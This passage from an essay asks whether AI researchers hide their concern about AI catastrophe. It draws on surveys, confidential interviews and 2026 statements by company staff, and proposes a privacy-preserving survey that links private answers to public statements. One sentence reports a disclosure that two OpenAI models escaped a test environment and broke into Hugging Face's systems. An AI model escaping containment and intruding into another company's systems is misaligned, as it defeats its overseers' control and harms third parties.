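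The Metasurvey's age is a bigger problem. Its respondents answered about six months before the release of ChatGPT and about a year before the open letters of 2023 made extinction a standard topic in AI news. What researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe have probably both changed since then, perhaps by different amounts. Nobody appears to have asked machine learning authors the paired questions more recently.

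### Confidential interviews in 2025

An interviewer can ask about silence more directly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research, and the possibility that each generation of systems would build a better one faster than the last.

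The team invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, took part. Seven participants came from a literature search on terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight from relevant conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and the team's own contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme that funded the study. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team looked for people with contrary views, but nearly everyone it approached had some connection to the subject, so they were unlike the typical silent researcher.

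Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team removed names from the transcripts, described participants only by role, and let them review their quotations before publication. Participants could therefore speak without their colleagues or employers knowing, though the interviewer knew who they were.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Nobody had to give a probability of extinction, and some participants were thinking mainly of a single company or country gaining too much power, so the 20 can't be counted as expecting an AI catastrophe.

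The company researchers all said that they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and had often given it little thought. But at least four of the nine academics must have counted automated research among the most severe risks, since only five participants left it out.

Some participants said that speaking up could harm academics. One company researcher said that academics can't talk about such things without losing funding. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The student's remark is more useful because it described his or her own surroundings, while the company researcher was describing universities from outside. Another doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, which would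 explain their silence even if they weren't afraid to speak.

In confidential interviews, the nine academics expressed less concern than the company researchers did. This is weak evidence that academics are not generally hiding strong concern, because the sample is small and a person who worries about looking like a crackpot might also be careful with a stranger. Still, the interviews suggest that the climate in universities discourages people from becoming concerned as well as from saying so. One professor called scepticism a cultural norm there, and said that academics who don't criticise look as if they don't know enough.

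### What company employees said in 2026

The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows how quickly people may speak publicly once they have little to lose by it. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees who signed alongside the head of their own company or research programme took little risk, and a few may have felt pressure to sign.

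John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Pluralistic ignorance ends once people's views are common knowledge, so a public list of names is a good way to correct it. But the list doesn't prove that pluralistic ignorance existed beforehand. The company researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews were already discussing the danger openly at work, so they may have learned more from the signatures about rival firms than about their own colleagues.

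Many signatures may also reflect new alarm. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (The statement's website gives the number of signatories as 1,171.) Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

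When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post.

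Several colleagues backed Coxon. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view a "common sentiment amongst my peers". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of progress frightening.

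Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see talk of AI's threat to humanity as a way to make products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt", and he had little to gain from one, since he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

Coxon's sincerity doesn't show how common the fear is. He named no one and gave no numbers, and frightened people may have confided in him because he was frightened too. The colleagues who replied chose to reply, and several worked on safety. He also claims that people who already talk to the press understate their fear, which is a different case from researchers who have never said anything. If he is right, the public statements of senior company staff are a poor guide to what they think, which is a reason to prefer confidential surveys to newspaper interviews.

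Coxon's colleagues and the July signatories are not representative of the academic authors who make up most of the silent researchers. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, so the two groups would differ even if nobody changed their mind. Company staff have also watched the systems improve from inside. A company may profit when its employees describe AI as immensely powerful, even dangerously so, while a professor who says the same may lose standing with reviewers. The gap between private and public opinion could therefore be much larger in one group than in the other.

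ESPAI's matching medians for universities and industry do not justify the substitution, because its industry group included anyone at a company who had published at one of the six venues, and many of them had nothing to do with frontier models.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have compared researchers' confidential answers with their own public statements, and there are only hints that people answer differently in public. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of AI risk specialists, one commenter suggested that estimates given publicly under a person's own name may be lower than others. The commenter thought this was one of several small effects. The survey also covered specialists, who are unlikely to be silent about AI risk.

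ESPAI's organisers, or anyone else with a list of conference authors, could make the comparison without learning who said what:

1. An independent custodian, such as a university data archive, gives every author on the list a random code and sends out the survey links. Only the custodian can connect codes to names.
2. One team searches the public record for each author, including open letters, essays, interviews and social media. It classes each person as publicly concerned, publicly dismissive, publicly undecided or silent, using only statements made before the survey began. This team never sees a survey answer.
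3. A second team runs the survey and sees answers and codes, but no names. At the end, it asks respondents whether the custodian may link their answers to their public record.
4. The custodian joins the two files for everyone who agreed, deletes the names and codes, and releases only totals for groups of at least 20 people.

The codes must be random. If the custodian calculated them from people's names, anyone with the conference programme could repeat the calculation and match answers to names. The minimum group size matters because outspoken researchers are few and well known. A table of publicly dismissive professors in one country might describe three people, and their colleagues could guess who they are. For the same reason, the organisers should not include a column on public statements in the individual responses they publish.

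Some people will refuse permission if they are asked at the end, and those with the most to hide may refuse most often. But if the organisers announced the matching in the invitation, respondents might change their answers to fit what they had already said in public. The organisers could check whether refusals had distorted the result by comparing the answers of people who agreed with those of people who refused.

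A survey the size of the 2023 wave would be large enough to compare outspoken researchers with silent ones. If one respondent in ten had spoken publicly, it would include about 280 outspoken people and 2,500 silent ones. The organisers could then reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance. They should report the concerned and the dismissive separately, because the two could cancel out in an average. At 15 minutes a person, searching the public record of all 2,778 respondents would take about 700 hours. The search would miss some statements, such as a talk to a department or a post in a language the team doesn't read. Some outspoken researchers would therefore be counted as silent, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

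The survey should include the Metasurvey's second question, adapted to ask what share of authors at these conferences would give catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. Pluralistic ignorance would describe silent researchers who gave a high probability themselves but wrongly guessed that few others would. If they guessed the share correctly, the organisers would need to find out why they had still said nothing. The survey could list reasons, from "I have never thought about it" to "it could harm my career", and let people tick more than one.

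The July statement makes another test possible, because some people who took ESPAI in 2023 have probably signed it since. With their permission, a custodian could compare the 2023 answers of signers who were silent then with those of company researchers who didn't sign. If the signers' answers already showed more concern, they were worried before they spoke publicly, as one would expect if they had been holding back. Similar answers would suggest that later events changed the signers' minds.

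A simpler version needs no matching. The organisers of any anonymous survey could ask respondents whether they have ever taken a public position on AI catastrophe, and whether they have discussed it with colleagues. Respondents would interpret "public position" differently, since some would count a reply on social media and others wouldn't. But the questions would add only a minute to the survey, and they would let readers separate silent researchers' answers from everyone else's for the first time.
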